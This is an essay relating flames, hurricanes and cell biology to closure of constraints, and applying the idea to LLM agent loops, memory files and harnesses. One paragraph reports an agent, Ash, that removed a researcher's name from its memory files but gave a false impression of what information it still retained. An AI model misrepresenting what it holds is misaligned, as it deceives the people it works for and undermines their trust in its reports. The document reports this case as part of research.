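# Self-maintenance and organizational closure in flames, hurricanes and self-perpetuating AI agent loops

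## Systems that exist only while energy flows, and AI agents that run in loops

In the philosophy of biology, self-maintenance means that a system's own activity contributes to conditions it needs in order to last. Living things do this, as when a plant grows the leaves that feed it. So do some nonliving things, such as a candle flame, which melts and vaporises the wax it burns and can last for hours. Some software now does too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents, programs built around a language model, that were instructed to respond to each other's messages and kept doing so for at least nine days.

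The flame and the exchange both keep going partly through what they do, which raises the question of whether either is more like an organism than the other. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, with several co-authors, have developed an account that distinguishes organisms from flames. On their account, an organism has many distinct parts that make and repair one another, an arrangement they call closure of constraints, or closure for short. They hold that a flame lacks closure. Applying the account to AI agents requires a little physics and a fairly exact description of what such an agent consists of.

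### Equilibrium, and order that needs a flow

A cup of coffee on a table cools to the temperature of the room, and then nothing more happens to its warmth. Physicists call the end state of such changes thermodynamic equilibrium: no net flow of heat or matter remains, and nothing changes on a large scale until something outside intervenes. An isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, drifts towards equilibrium and stays there. An open system exchanges both, and it can stay away from equilibrium for as long as the traffic lasts. (Physicists also speak of a "closed" system when energy crosses its boundary and matter does not. That sense of the word has nothing to do with closure of constraints.)

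The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences distinguished equilibrium structures from dissipative structures in *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), its press release on Ilya Prigogine's award. An equilibrium structure, such as a crystal, stays ordered even when sealed off from its surroundings. A dissipative structure is an ordered pattern that forms and lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. According to the Academy, Prigogine chose the name "dissipative structures" to stress that they exist only together with their environment.

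The standard example is a thin layer of liquid between two horizontal plates. When both plates have the same temperature, the liquid looks the same everywhere. When the lower plate is slightly warmer, heat passes upward by conduction and the liquid stays still. Above a certain temperature difference, the liquid starts to move. Warm liquid rises, cools near the top plate and sinks nearby, and the layer divides into rotating cells of similar size. These are called Bénard cells, after Henri Bénard, the French physicist who studied them in 1900. Neighbouring cells turn in opposite directions. Each cell's direction depends on tiny disturbances at the start, so a second run can produce the opposite pattern, but a small push will not reverse a cell that is already turning. The cells disappear when the heating stops.

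Why is there a threshold at all? Liquid near the bottom is warmer, and so lighter, than the liquid above it, and a parcel that happens to drift upward gets a push from buoyancy. Viscosity slows the parcel down. Heat also leaks out of it into the cooler liquid around it, which removes the difference in density that was pushing it. The Rayleigh number compares the push with these two losses:

Ra = gβ(T_bottom − T_top)L³ / (να)

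In this formula g is the acceleration due to gravity, β the fraction by which the liquid expands per degree, L the depth of the layer, ν the kinematic viscosity and α the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast heat spreads through the liquid. Between two rigid plates, cells appear once Ra passes about 1,708. For water at room temperature in a layer 5 millimetres deep, that takes a difference of roughly one degree. Since the depth enters as a cube, a layer half as deep needs about eight times the difference. (The well-known hexagons, including Bénard's own, mostly have another cause, differences in surface tension where the liquid has a free surface. Between plates, long rolls are more usual.)

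Every quantity in the formula is set from outside the circulation. The Earth determines gravity, and the experimenter determines the rest by choosing the liquid, the depth and the heating. The circulation also doesn't make the heater or the plates.

Organisms also need a flow of energy. *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) describes them as open dissipative systems that lower the entropy (roughly, the disorder) inside themselves and raise the entropy of their surroundings by more. The need for a flow therefore does not distinguish an animal from a pan of warm oil. Moreno and Mossio look for the difference in what steers the flow and where the steering parts come from.

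### A ball on an inclined plane

When a ball is released at the top of an inclined plane, gravity pulls it straight down, but the surface blocks that path and the ball rolls along the slope. The rolling is a process, a change in which something is altered, consumed or produced. The plane is a constraint because it steers the process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. Tilting the plane another way would change where the ball ends up, even though the plane supplies none of the energy. Ten thousand balls might wear a groove in soft wood, so "unchanged" always refers to a particular period, here the second or two of a single roll.

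Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, divide up living things in the same way and define a constraint exactly by two formal conditions. Blood vessels are a simple example of a constraint. El-Hani and colleagues point out that about 5.6 litres of blood circulates through the human body three times a minute, and that over that time the vessels direct the blood and keep the shape that lets them do so.

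A carpenter made the plane, and if it cracks, the rolling ball won't repair it. Blood vessels are different because the blood they carry feeds the cells that renew the vessel walls. Over a few heartbeats, a vessel seems as independent of the blood flow it steers as the plane is of the ball. Over months, the vessel depends on that flow, by way of other parts of the body that have their own functions and need blood themselves.

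### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input, and ordinary conversations do not change them. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as the entire sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that goes into one call of the model. An agent program puts its standing instructions, the system prompt, at the start of this sequence in every call. The context cannot keep growing, because it has a maximum length, the context window, and the model's reasoning often gets worse well before the context reaches that limit.

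The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything it needs from an earlier call has to be passed back to it. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, call it stateless for this reason. They locate the agent in the loop around the model, in which the model proposes a step, other components carry it out, and the result becomes part of the next input. The harness is the program that runs this loop, passing text to the model and carrying out its tool calls. Tools are ordinary code that reads a file, searches the web or sends a message. Since the model can only produce text, a tool call starts as text in an agreed format, which the harness recognises and acts on.

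Suppose a user asks an agent why a program crashes. The harness assembles the context and calls the model, which outputs a request to open the error log. The harness opens the log, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. The context now holds the system prompt, the user's question, the model's request and the log. The model processes all of it as if for the first time, and its only link to the earlier call is this text.

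The loop also needs a stopping rule. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool call. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) list limits that need not depend on the model's output: a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a cap on retries, and a budget. They add that a limit helps only if it covers the path that repeats, and that developers sometimes put it elsewhere.

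Memory files carry text from one session to the next. They are stored on disk, and the harness loads all or part of them into the context of a later session. Without them, very little survives. Devarajan and colleagues had a coding agent add measuring software to a genomics program. The agent tried three ways of installing the software before one worked, and it finished the job in 50 tool calls. The output of 49 of those calls was recorded only in a transcript that was lost when the session ended. The researchers say a second run would have had to find everything out again, using another 2.84 million input tokens.

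An agent's context can also retain information that has been deleted from its memory files. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash removed a researcher's name from its memory files at the researcher's demand. A colleague then caught Ash in a contradiction, because the context of the running session still contained the whole earlier conversation. Ash had told the truth about the files but had given a false impression of what information it still had.

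The weights and the harness fairly closely resemble the plane in the ball-and-plane example. They steer each call without being changed by it, and they were made by other people, since a company trained the weights and programmers wrote the harness. Memory files resemble the plane less closely, because the agent's own tool calls can write them and they then steer later calls. In OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Shapira and colleagues used, the agent can rewrite even the file that holds its operating instructions. Because present-day agents can change what steers them, they are worth comparing with organisms in detail.

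An AI agent also differs physically from Bénard cells. Its computation stops at once when the computer loses power, much as the cells fade when the heating stops. But its weights and files stay on the disk without any flow of energy, which makes them more like the crystal. The agent can resume from its files when the power returns, whereas reheating the liquid forms new cells, which may turn in the opposite direction.

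### Three kinds of loop

An agent's output can come back to it as input by several routes. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, distinguishes the context window, the files that an agent rereads at each scheduled waking, and the replies of other agents. Three kinds of AI system rely on these routes and can run long enough to invite comparison with a flame:

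- A conversation loop is an exchange in which each AI agent's message prompts the next, with no effective stopping rule, as in the nine-day case.
- A retry cycle consists of repeated attempts at a failed step, where the failure triggers the next attempt; Hou and colleagues count retry logic among the sources of what they call infinite agentic loops.
- A persistent agent is one that is woken again and again and carries memory from one session to the next, like the six that Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, ran for about twelve weeks, with files about each agent's identity placed in its context at every waking.

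Masumori and colleagues cite Moreno and Mossio and take from this tradition the idea that life-like autonomy means acting in ways that help one continue to exist. They do not claim to have made artificial life. Their definition of autonomy is so broad that it almost includes a candle flame, unless "acting" already excludes it, and Moreno and Mossio themselves require much more.

Their account goes back to Immanuel Kant, whose *Critique of Judgment* (1790) described an organism as an "organised and self-organising being" whose parts are cause and effect of one another's form. His example was a tree, in which each part's preservation depends on that of the others. Kant doubted that natural science could ever explain such a thing, and treated purpose in nature as a guide for research. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that Moreno, Mossio and their colleagues keep the mutual dependence of the parts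 but drop Kant's further thought that the parts presuppose an idea of the whole. In 1967 the psychologist Jean Piaget observed that an organism is open to exchanges with its environment but closed as a cycle of processes that sustain one another. Prigogine supplied a physics of order in open systems that covers both convection cells and animals. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) then described organisms as self-maintaining systems that are both closed and differentiated, meaning that they produce distinct parts which contribute to their maintenance in different ways. The paper used the hurricane as an objection to a rival theory of biological functions. Countless small movements add up to a hurricane's large pattern, yet nobody says that a parcel of its air has a function in the way a heart has the function of pumping blood. Mossio, Bich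 and Moreno (2013) proposed a narrower notion of closure, closure of constraints, as what sets biological systems apart from other natural systems. Montévil and Mossio published the formal treatment in 2015, the same year as Moreno and Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy*.

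## How a candle flame and a hurricane keep themselves going

Mossio and colleagues took their description of the candle flame from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who had already used it as a standard example of self-maintenance. Bickhard thinks that the world consists of processes, so we need to explain why anything lasts. In *The Interactivist Model*, he explains that an atom lasts because breaking it up would take more energy than it usually meets. To last, a dissipative structure such as a flame needs something to hold it away from equilibrium.

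A candle flame helps keep itself going, but some systems are maintained entirely from outside. Bickhard, in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, gives the example of a chemical bath that electric pumps feed from external reservoirs. The chemicals may form interesting patterns, but they don't help keep the pumps running.

### The flame, step by step

The flame melts wax at the top of the candle, and the liquid climbs the wick. Near the top of the wick, heat turns the liquid into vapour, which mixes with oxygen and burns. Solid wax hardly burns at all, which is why a candle without a wick is difficult to light. Some of the heat from the burning vapour melts and vaporises more wax, and some keeps the gas hot enough to ignite fresh vapour. The hot gas is also lighter than the air around it, so it rises, carrying away carbon dioxide and water vapour and drawing in fresh air from below.

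In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard lists three ways a candle flame helps keep itself burning: it maintains its temperature, vaporises wax and drives convection. Burning a gram of paraffin releases roughly 45 kilojoules, while melting and vaporising a gram takes only one or two. The flame can therefore lose most of its heat to the room and still supply itself with fuel.

A flame's activity is necessary for the flame to last but never sufficient, because the flame does not supply the wick, the wax, the air or gravity. A manufacturer made the wick and the wax, and plants and algae put the oxygen into the air. Without gravity, hot gas does not rise. When astronauts burned candles in orbit, the flames were small, round and bluish because oxygen reached them mainly by diffusion. Bickhard therefore limits the claim about convection to standard atmospheric and gravitational conditions.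 Mossio and colleagues add that self-maintenance always refers to a given environment and does not mean independence from it.

The flame also uses up the wax it needs, so a system can maintain some of the conditions it needs to last while depleting others.

These contributions can also fail. Bickhard mentions a candle that runs out of wax, one doused with water, and a flame that loses heat faster than burning replaces it. A coil of cold copper wire lowered over a small flame will put it out in this last way, even with plenty of wax and air. A candle flame can only burn, as Bickhard observes, while a bacterium can change what it does when conditions get worse.

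Bickhard builds a theory of biological function on this basis, in which something serves a function for a system when it helps keep that system far from equilibrium. Function is therefore relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, serves a function for the parasite and may harm the host. The definition is broad enough to imply that rising gas serves a function for a candle flame. Mossio and colleagues avoid this implication by also requiring differentiation.

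### The hurricane as a heat engine

Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, explains in *The Theory of Hurricanes* (1991) how a hurricane contributes to its own energy supply. The tropical sea and the air just above it usually differ in temperature by less than one degree. Heat still passes from the sea to the air because the air is not saturated with water vapour, so seawater evaporates into it and takes heat from the sea.

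Stronger wind evaporates more water, so the air spiralling in towards the centre of the storm carries more heat. As the air rises, its vapour condenses and warms the column of air above the sea. A warm column weighs less than a cool one of the same height, so the pressure at the surface falls. The larger pressure difference pulls air inward harder, which strengthens the wind further. The air also spins faster as it nears the centre, as a skater does when pulling in their arms. Emanuel calls the dependence of heat transfer on wind the principal feedback that lets hurricanes develop.

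A real hurricane takes in energy from the sea when water evaporates. Condensation later releases that heat and affects how it reaches the air, but it doesn't add energy to the storm. Emanuel compares the common claim that condensation powers a hurricane to saying that falling counterweights drive an elevator upward. The sums are correct, but it makes more sense to treat the elevator and its counterweight as one system with a motor. Emanuel and Sobel, in *Tropical Cyclone Theory*, call condensation an internal conversion of energy and point out that researchers have simulated hurricanes in perfectly dry air.

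The whole circulation resembles a Carnot engine, the idealised engine that turns the largest possible share of heat into work between two given temperatures. Emanuel (2006), in *Hurricanes*, describes four stages:

1. Air flows in along the sea surface towards lower pressure. It expands and takes up heat while its temperature stays nearly constant.
2. It turns upward in the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the eye, and expands further with almost no exchange of heat with its surroundings.
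3. High up and far from the centre, it loses heat to space as infrared radiation.
4. It sinks, and the rising pressure compresses and warms it.

The last two stages are included partly for convenience. In a real storm, the air flowing out at the top usually joins other weather systems, but computer models with a closed cycle behave very much like real storms.

The efficiency depends only on the temperature T_s at which the engine takes in heat and the temperature T_o at which it gives heat off, both in kelvins. For a sea surface near 300 K (27 °C) and outflow near 200 K (−73 °C):

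ε = (T_s − T_o) / T_s = (300 − 200) / 300 = 1/3

At most a third of the heat a hurricane takes in can become wind energy, and the rest leaves at the cold end. Emanuel gives one third as the typical value for the tropics.

An ordinary engine does work on something else, such as a wheel. Emanuel (2003) explains in *Tropical Cyclones* that a hurricane's work goes into overcoming friction, mostly in the air near the sea surface, and that friction turns the wind's energy back into heat. This happens at the hot end of the cycle, so some of the waste heat re-enters the cycle.

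The effect on the wind is easy to work out. Let v be the wind speed, and let E measure how far the sea and the air are from equilibrium. In suitable units, the sea supplies heat at the rate vE, and friction returns heat at the rate v³. In a steady storm the engine has to produce as much wind energy as friction destroys:

v³ = [(T_s − T_o) / T_s] × (vE + v³)

Solving for v gives the formula in Emanuel's 2006 article:

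v² = [(T_s − T_o) / T_o] × E

With the temperatures above, v² equals E/2. If friction returned no heat, v² would equal only E/3, so the recycled heat makes the maximum wind about 22% faster. The storm doesn't grow forever because the energy lost to friction increases with the cube of the wind speed, while the heat from the sea increases only in proportion to it. Beyond a certain speed, friction removes more wind energy than the engine produces.

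The storm's size and rotation also help sustain it. An ordinary cloud a few hundred metres wide mixes quickly with the dry air around it. Much less dry air gets into the core of a tropical cyclone, because the core can be a hundred kilometres or more across, which gives it little surface for its volume, and because its rotation resists sideways movement of air.

A hurricane depends on many conditions it doesn't supply, including a warm sea and a cold upper atmosphere. The sun heats the sea, and greenhouse gases radiate heat back down to it, which keeps the sea and the air out of equilibrium. Another condition is the Earth's rotation. According to Emanuel, tropical cyclones seldom form within five degrees of the equator, where the ground hardly turns about the vertical.

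A hurricane also reduces its own supply of heat. Its winds stir up cold water from below, and Emanuel reports that the surface can cool by as much as 5 °C. Cooling of about 2.5 °C is enough to reverse the flow of heat. This may be one reason few storms reach the maximum wind the theory allows. A candle similarly depletes its wax, though this doesn't limit how hot the flame gets.

A hurricane usually dies quickly after it moves over land. Emanuel and Sobel explain this by heat capacity. The ocean holds enough heat to supply a storm for days, but land releases very little in that time because its top layer cools and heat from deeper down arrives too slowly. At sea, wind blowing across the surface increases the storm's heat supply. Over land, the wind still blows at first, but there is hardly any heat to take up, and friction continues to slow the wind until it dies down.

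### Whether the pattern does any of the work

Mossio and the philosopher Leonardo Bich report a dispute over whether structures of this kind contribute to the conditions they need. Prigogine, Bickhard and the philosopher of biology Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo hold that they do. The physicists Philip Anderson, Daniel Stein and James Crutchfield and the systems theorists Gianfranco Minati and Eliano Pessa hold that outside conditions suffice to explain the structure, and that the pattern plays no causal role.

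In 2009, Mossio and colleagues firmly agreed with Prigogine. They wrote that the large-scale pattern exerts at least one constraint on the small-scale motion, which helps maintain the flow of energy or matter. They called the resulting circle "organizational closure". Their use of the term was broader than closure of constraints and covered flames and hurricanes as well as organisms.

The sceptical view is easiest to understand with Bénard cells, whose threshold depends only on outside conditions. The apparatus gives a fairly complete explanation of why there are cells at all, although the pattern does affect where each molecule goes, since a molecule in a cell moves with that cell.

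Flames and hurricanes are harder for the sceptics because they are bistable, meaning that the same outside conditions allow two lasting states, running and stopped. Suppose two identical candles stand on the same table, one lit and one unlit. The unlit candle will stay unlit for years, and the lit one will burn until the wax runs out. Outside conditions don't explain this difference, because the wax, wick, air and gravity are the same for both.

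A simple heat balance shows how both states can last:

C × dT/dt = P(T) − L(T)

Here T is the temperature around the wick, C is the heat capacity of that region, P is the rate at which burning produces heat, and L is the rate at which heat escapes. L grows steadily as T rises above room temperature. P is almost zero in a cold candle, increases steeply once wax vaporises and ignites, and then levels off because the wick can deliver only so much wax and the air only so much oxygen.

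If one draws P and L as curves, they cross three times. At the lowest crossing the candle is cold, and at the highest it is burning. After a small disturbance, the temperature returns to whichever of these it was at. The middle crossing is a tipping point: from slightly below it the wick cools down, and from slightly above it the flame grows to full size. A match takes the candle past the tipping point, and a puff of air can take it back. (A real flame has many temperatures, so this is a simplification, but it captures why a half-lit candle doesn't stay half-lit.)

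A hurricane, like a candle flame, needs something else to start it. Only about 80 tropical cyclones form each year, even though much of the tropical ocean could supply one with energy. According to Emanuel, hurricanes never arise spontaneously, even in favourable conditions. They grow from disturbances that already exist for other reasons, such as waves in the winds over Africa or clusters of thunderstorms that drift out to sea.

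Computer experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can hold the sea and the atmosphere fixed and change only the starting whirl. Richard Rotunno and Emanuel did this in 1987 and found that a storm grew only when the whirl was strong and compact enough. Emanuel later built a much simpler model and tried two starting strengths, equivalent to winds of roughly 13 and 3 metres per second on the typical scale he gives. The stronger whirl weakened for a while and then grew into an intense, nearly steady storm, while the weaker one never grew.

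Emanuel traces the threshold to dry air a few kilometres up. In a young storm, some of the rain evaporates in this air and cools it, and the cooled air sinks to the surface. At first the sinking air dries the surface layer faster than the sea can moisten it, which hinders the storm. The clouds gradually moisten the air above. Once that air is moist enough, the downdrafts have less effect, heat from the sea more than offsets them, and the wind increases. When Emanuel left shallow, non-raining clouds out of the model, the threshold disappeared and even the weak whirl grew.

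An older theory, which had no such threshold, held that storms grow from energy already stored in the atmosphere. It implied that any small disturbance should grow wherever enough energy is available. Emanuel objects that, under this theory, hurricanes should form over continents in the warmer months and rarely over the oceans, the opposite of what happens. This is some evidence that favourable surroundings are not enough, at least for hurricanes.

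As of 1991, nobody had systematically tested Emanuel's explanation in real storms, and Emanuel and Sobel still consider the formation of tropical cyclones one of the great unsolved problems of tropical meteorology. Emanuel also notes that in computer models storms can form without any trigger if the sea is somewhat warmer, or the rotation somewhat faster, than in nature. In those conditions a hurricane would start the way Bénard cells do. So hurricanes are bistable only within a certain range of conditions, which includes the Earth's present ones.

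Bistability also doesn't prove self-maintenance. A light switch stays up or down under the same outside conditions, but a spring holds it in place without any flow of energy, so its stability is closer to that of Bickhard's atom. A candle flame is a better example of self-maintenance because it would go out within moments if the burning stopped supplying heat.

### What the sceptics can still say

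Sceptics answer that initial conditions explain the difference. Someone held a match to one candle and not to the other. A physical explanation always needs a starting state as well as the outside conditions, and including both resolves the puzzle of the two candles. The same applies to the storms, because one patch of sea had a strong enough whirl above it and the other did not.

This is a good answer as far as it goes, but it changes the claim. Outside conditions no longer suffice, because the explanation now includes the starting state. The match also went out at eleven. If the candle is still burning at noon, the hot gas, melted wax and rising air distinguish it from its neighbour at that time. Bickhard makes the general point that the past can affect the future only through the present state, though he is arguing against theories that define a heart's function by its evolutionary history.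 The match affects the flame at noon only through an hour of burning, in which each minute's heat vaporised some of the wax that burned in the next.

The details of how a flame or hurricane started also stop mattering fairly soon. A match and a lighter produce the same candle flame. The formula for a hurricane's maximum wind includes two temperatures and a measure of disequilibrium, but nothing about the original disturbance. The starting state determines whether the system ends up running or stopped. After that, a good explanation of why it keeps running has to include the effects of its own activity.

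A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the *pattern* does anything. The hot gas at noon consists of molecules, and each one moves because of the forces on it. On this view, "the flame" is a convenient name for those molecules, and the pattern exerts no additional force.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this line of thought its best-known form. If a higher-level thing has effects, either the particles already produce those effects, which makes the higher-level thing redundant, or it adds something new, which makes physics incomplete at the level of particles. Bickhard considers the argument valid but rejects the premise that causal power belongs to particles and that organisation is only the setting in which they act. Bickhard argues that, according to quantum field theory, there are no fundamental particles, only fields, and that fields always have some organisation, so if organisation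 could not be a cause, nothing could.

This may be enough to reopen the question, but I don't think it settles it for candles. Fields are organised, but this doesn't show that a flame has any causal power beyond that of the fields in and around it.

In *Emergence Explained*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott takes a position in between. He holds that interactions between higher-level things always reduce to the basic forces of physics, but that these things are real and obey laws of their own. For example, a running program can be described without mentioning electrons, yet it stops when someone unplugs the computer because moving electrons carry out all of its operations.

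Anderson held a similar view. In a well-known paper that Abbott quotes, he fully accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. So a person can doubt that dissipative structures play a causal role without doubting higher-level explanation in general.

No experiment on a candle seems able to settle the remaining dispute, since both sides expect the same temperatures, airflow and result when someone blows the flame out. Self-maintenance, as Bickhard defines it, requires only that burning now helps to provide the heat and vapour for burning a moment later. That is true whether one attributes this effect to the flame or to its molecules.

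## Closure of constraints: how the parts of an organism maintain one another

Self-maintenance alone doesn't distinguish a living cell from a candle flame. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio define constraint, dependence, direct dependence and closure. Their definition of closure is narrower than the one Mossio and colleagues gave in 2009.

### Constraints and their time scales

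Take any process in which A becomes B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. **Difference.** At time scale τ, the process turns out differently when C acts on it than when C does not.
2. **Conservation.** At the same time scale, the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels keep their shape as blood circulates, so they meet the conservation condition for the transport of oxygen. They also meet the difference condition, because they make that transport much faster. Blood flowing through them carries oxygen from the lungs to the neighbourhood of every cell in well under a minute. Without vessels, oxygen could spread only by diffusion, which takes a few hundredths of a second to cross a hundredth of a millimetre of water but would take years to cross a metre.

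Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, often enormously, so they meet the difference condition. They also meet the conservation condition, because an enzyme leaves the reaction in the same form it entered. During the reaction, the enzyme does change, because it binds to the reactant and may gain or lose electrons or protons. It also breaks down eventually. An enzyme is therefore a constraint at the time scale of one complete reaction, but not at much shorter or much longer ones. Likewise, an AI agent's memory file could be a constraint on a single call of the model but not on a week of calls.

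The time scale τ reflects how fast a process runs, so it can be much shorter than the time the process lasts. Bacteria can digest milk sugar with the enzyme lactase for days, but τ is the time they take to digest a given quantity of it. The time scale also depends on which process we mean. It is the circulation time for oxygen travelling round the whole body, but a fraction of a second for oxygen passing along one short piece of artery.

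C meets the difference condition only if it changes how the process runs. A glass bead at the bottom of a test tube is not a constraint on the reaction if the reaction runs exactly as it would without the bead.

A constraint also supplies no matter or energy to the process, because it would lose whatever it supplied and so fail the conservation condition. Montévil and Mossio apply this to the heart, which sets the blood moving, by separating its architecture from its fuel. The architecture includes the shape of the chambers, the contracting fibres and the tissue that conducts the electrical signal. It stays the same over a beat, and they count it as the constraint. The energy comes from fuel in the heart's muscle cells, which they count as part of the process because each beat uses it up. Whether ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, is a constraint depends on the process being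 considered. It is not a constraint on a reaction that uses up its energy, but it is a constraint on the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because at the end of the transfer it is back in its original state.

Constraints add neither matter nor energy, but an organism depends on them to make some processes happen fast enough. Most reactions in a cell could in principle happen without enzymes, but some would take centuries. Over unlimited time, an enzyme only restricts what happens to one of many outcomes that were already possible, but within a cell's lifetime it brings about an outcome that would otherwise almost never occur. Montévil and Mossio use this difference between timescales to reconcile their view with that of the philosopher Alicia Juarrero, who describes biological constraints as enabling rather than limiting.

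### Dependence, and direct dependence

Constraints wear out, so something has to replace or repair them if the processes they steer are to continue. A constraint C1 at time scale τ1 depends on C2 if C2 constrains, at time scale τ2, a process that produces the aspects of C1 that matter for its role. Montévil and Mossio then call C2 generative for C1.

A ribosome, a large molecular machine, builds an enzyme by linking amino acids in the order given by a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. The ribosome and the RNA strand both affect which enzyme results, and building it uses up neither. The enzyme therefore depends on both as constraints on its production. The amino acids are also necessary, but they become part of the enzyme, so they are material for the process rather than constraints on it.

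Dependence between constraints is easily confused with dependence between processes. A bakery can't bake bread until a mill has ground the flour, so baking depends on milling. But the millstones don't build or repair the oven, so there is no dependence between the two constraints. Similarly, one enzyme may make the substance that a second enzyme works on. The second reaction then depends on the first, but the first enzyme does not help produce the second enzyme.

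Montévil and Mossio also distinguish direct from indirect dependence. Roughly, C1 depends directly on C2 if C2 steers the last step in producing at least one relevant aspect of C1. C1 can therefore depend on C2 directly for one aspect and indirectly for another. In animals and plants, for example, many proteins, including enzymes, go through further steps after a ribosome has linked their amino acids, and other proteins help them reach their final shape. The shape of such an enzyme depends directly on these helper proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, while the number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the messenger RNA.

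Montévil and Mossio need this distinction to exclude loosely connected groups. In a band of people where some hunt and others cook, the hunters and cooks depend on each other, but many steps separate the hunt from the upkeep of anyone's body. They suggest that the dependence on hunting is therefore indirect, so the band doesn't form a single closed system as an organism does.

This is probably the least secure of the four definitions. They say they have no theoretical justification for giving direct dependence such an important role, and appeal instead to the tight integration of organisms. Whether a step is the last one also depends on how finely one divides the process. If a biochemist discovered another folding step, some dependences that had counted as direct would now count as indirect, even though nothing in the cell had changed.

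### The closed set

A set of constraints has *overall closure* if every member meets two conditions:

- It depends directly on at least one other member.
- At least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

A closed set has *strict closure* if it can't be split into two sets that are each closed. Without this condition, two cats in different houses would together count as one closed system, because each constraint in either cat depends on another constraint and has another that depends on it. Montévil and Mossio use "closure" on its own to mean strict closure.

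They illustrate the definition with a network of five constraints. C1 to C4 each depend on another constraint, and C2 to C5 each help to produce another. How C1 and C5 connect to the rest makes no difference to the result, and one wiring that fits is this:

| Constraint | Depends on | Helps to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | C2 | nothing in the network |
| C2 | C3 | C4 and C1 |
| C3 | C4 | C2 |
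| C4 | C2 and C5 | C3 |
| C5 | nothing in the network | C4 |

C2, C3 and C4 form a ring: C4 helps to produce C3, C3 helps to produce C2, and C2 helps to produce C4. Each depends on one of the others and helps to produce the other, so the three have overall closure. They also have strict closure, because removing any one breaks the ring.

C1 falls outside the closure because no other constraint depends on it, like an abandoned web that a spider made but no longer uses. C5 helps produce C4, and the ring may even need it, but it also falls outside because nothing in the network produces it. Gravity and the slope of the ground are in this position for most animals. To belong to the closure, a constraint must both affect the system and be affected by it.

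Taken literally, the 2015 definition has the odd consequence that a beekeeper, a hive and its bees can form a single closed system even if the bees do nothing for the beekeeper. Suppose the beekeeper builds the hive and a colony lives in it. The beekeeper's body is closed, and assume the colony is too. The hive depends on the beekeeper, and the bees depend on the hive. If all these constraints are taken as one set, each depends on another and has another depending on it. The set also can't be split into two closed systems, because the hive fits in neither. Nothing in the beekeeper's body depends on the hive, and nothing in the colony made it.

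Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) had avoided this problem in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* by requiring that each constraint be maintained by another whose own maintenance depends on the first. The hive does not meet this requirement, because the beekeeper does not depend on the hive. Adding the requirement to the 2015 conditions gives what all these authors seem to intend, a set in which every member depends, directly or indirectly, on every other.

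### A small cell

A few parts of a bacterium are enough to show what a closed set looks like in practice:

| Constraint | Process it steers | What helps to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enzymes | Reactions that make lipids, amino acids and the building blocks of RNA | Ribosomes, which build the enzymes |
| Ribosomes | The linking of amino acids into proteins | Enzymes, which copy the RNA that ribosomes contain; the membrane, which keeps the ingredients together |
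| Membrane | The movement of molecules into and out of the cell | Enzymes, which make its lipids |

Enzymes, the membrane and ribosomes are each produced and each help produce something else. They form a ring in which enzymes make the membrane's lipids, the membrane holds together the ingredients for ribosomes, and ribosomes build enzymes. Enzymes and ribosomes also form a shorter ring. A real cell has many such rings, and Montévil and Mossio identify the membrane and the ribosomes as parts on which many other constraints depend.

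The table leaves out DNA, which many people would put first. Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, agree that DNA is indispensable as a template for making proteins, but they reject the view that genes are the fundamental cause of an organism's organisation. A gene has an effect only in a cell that already has the machinery to copy and translate it, and other parts of the cell make that machinery. On their account, DNA is one of the parts that depend on and help maintain one another.

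They also point out that the parts of a rock survive when it breaks, as do the parts of a computer when someone takes it apart. They overstate the contrast a little when they say that the parts of an organism exist only as long as the organism does. Manufacturers put enzymes in washing powder, where they last for months, and biologists routinely burst bacteria open and use the ribosomes to make proteins in a test tube for some hours. But outside the cell, these parts lose their source of repair, and nothing replaces them when they wear out unless somebody adds more.

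### Why a closed system needs both slow and fast dependence

Every constraint in a closed set acts at one time scale, τs, and is produced at another, τd. In the ring above, C3 acts at τ3 and is produced at τ4 by a process that C4 constrains, so τs − τd for C3 is τ3 − τ4.

If this difference is negative, C3 depends on something slower than itself. Montévil and Mossio call this slow dependence. If the difference is positive, C3 depends on something faster, which they call fast dependence. They state that closure always involves both kinds, and a short calculation shows why. C2 depends on C3, C3 on C4, and C4 on C2, so the three differences add up to

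(τ2 − τ3) + (τ3 − τ4) + (τ4 − τ2) = 0

The differences between neighbours' time scales sum to zero however long the ring is, because each time scale is added once and subtracted once. Unless all the time scales are equal, at least one difference is positive and at least one is negative. The definition of dependence excludes equal scales for neighbours, because a constraint can't stay the same at the scale at which another process is producing it.

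In a fast-growing bacterium, an enzyme might complete a reaction in 0.1 seconds, a ribosome needs about 20 seconds to build a medium-sized protein, and the membrane has to keep the ingredients together for the roughly 120 seconds it takes to assemble a ribosome. The membrane depends on enzymes, which work on a shorter timescale (120 − 0.1 = 119.9). Ribosomes depend on the membrane (20 − 120 = −100) and enzymes depend on ribosomes (0.1 − 20 = −19.9), so both depend on something slower. The three differences add up to zero.

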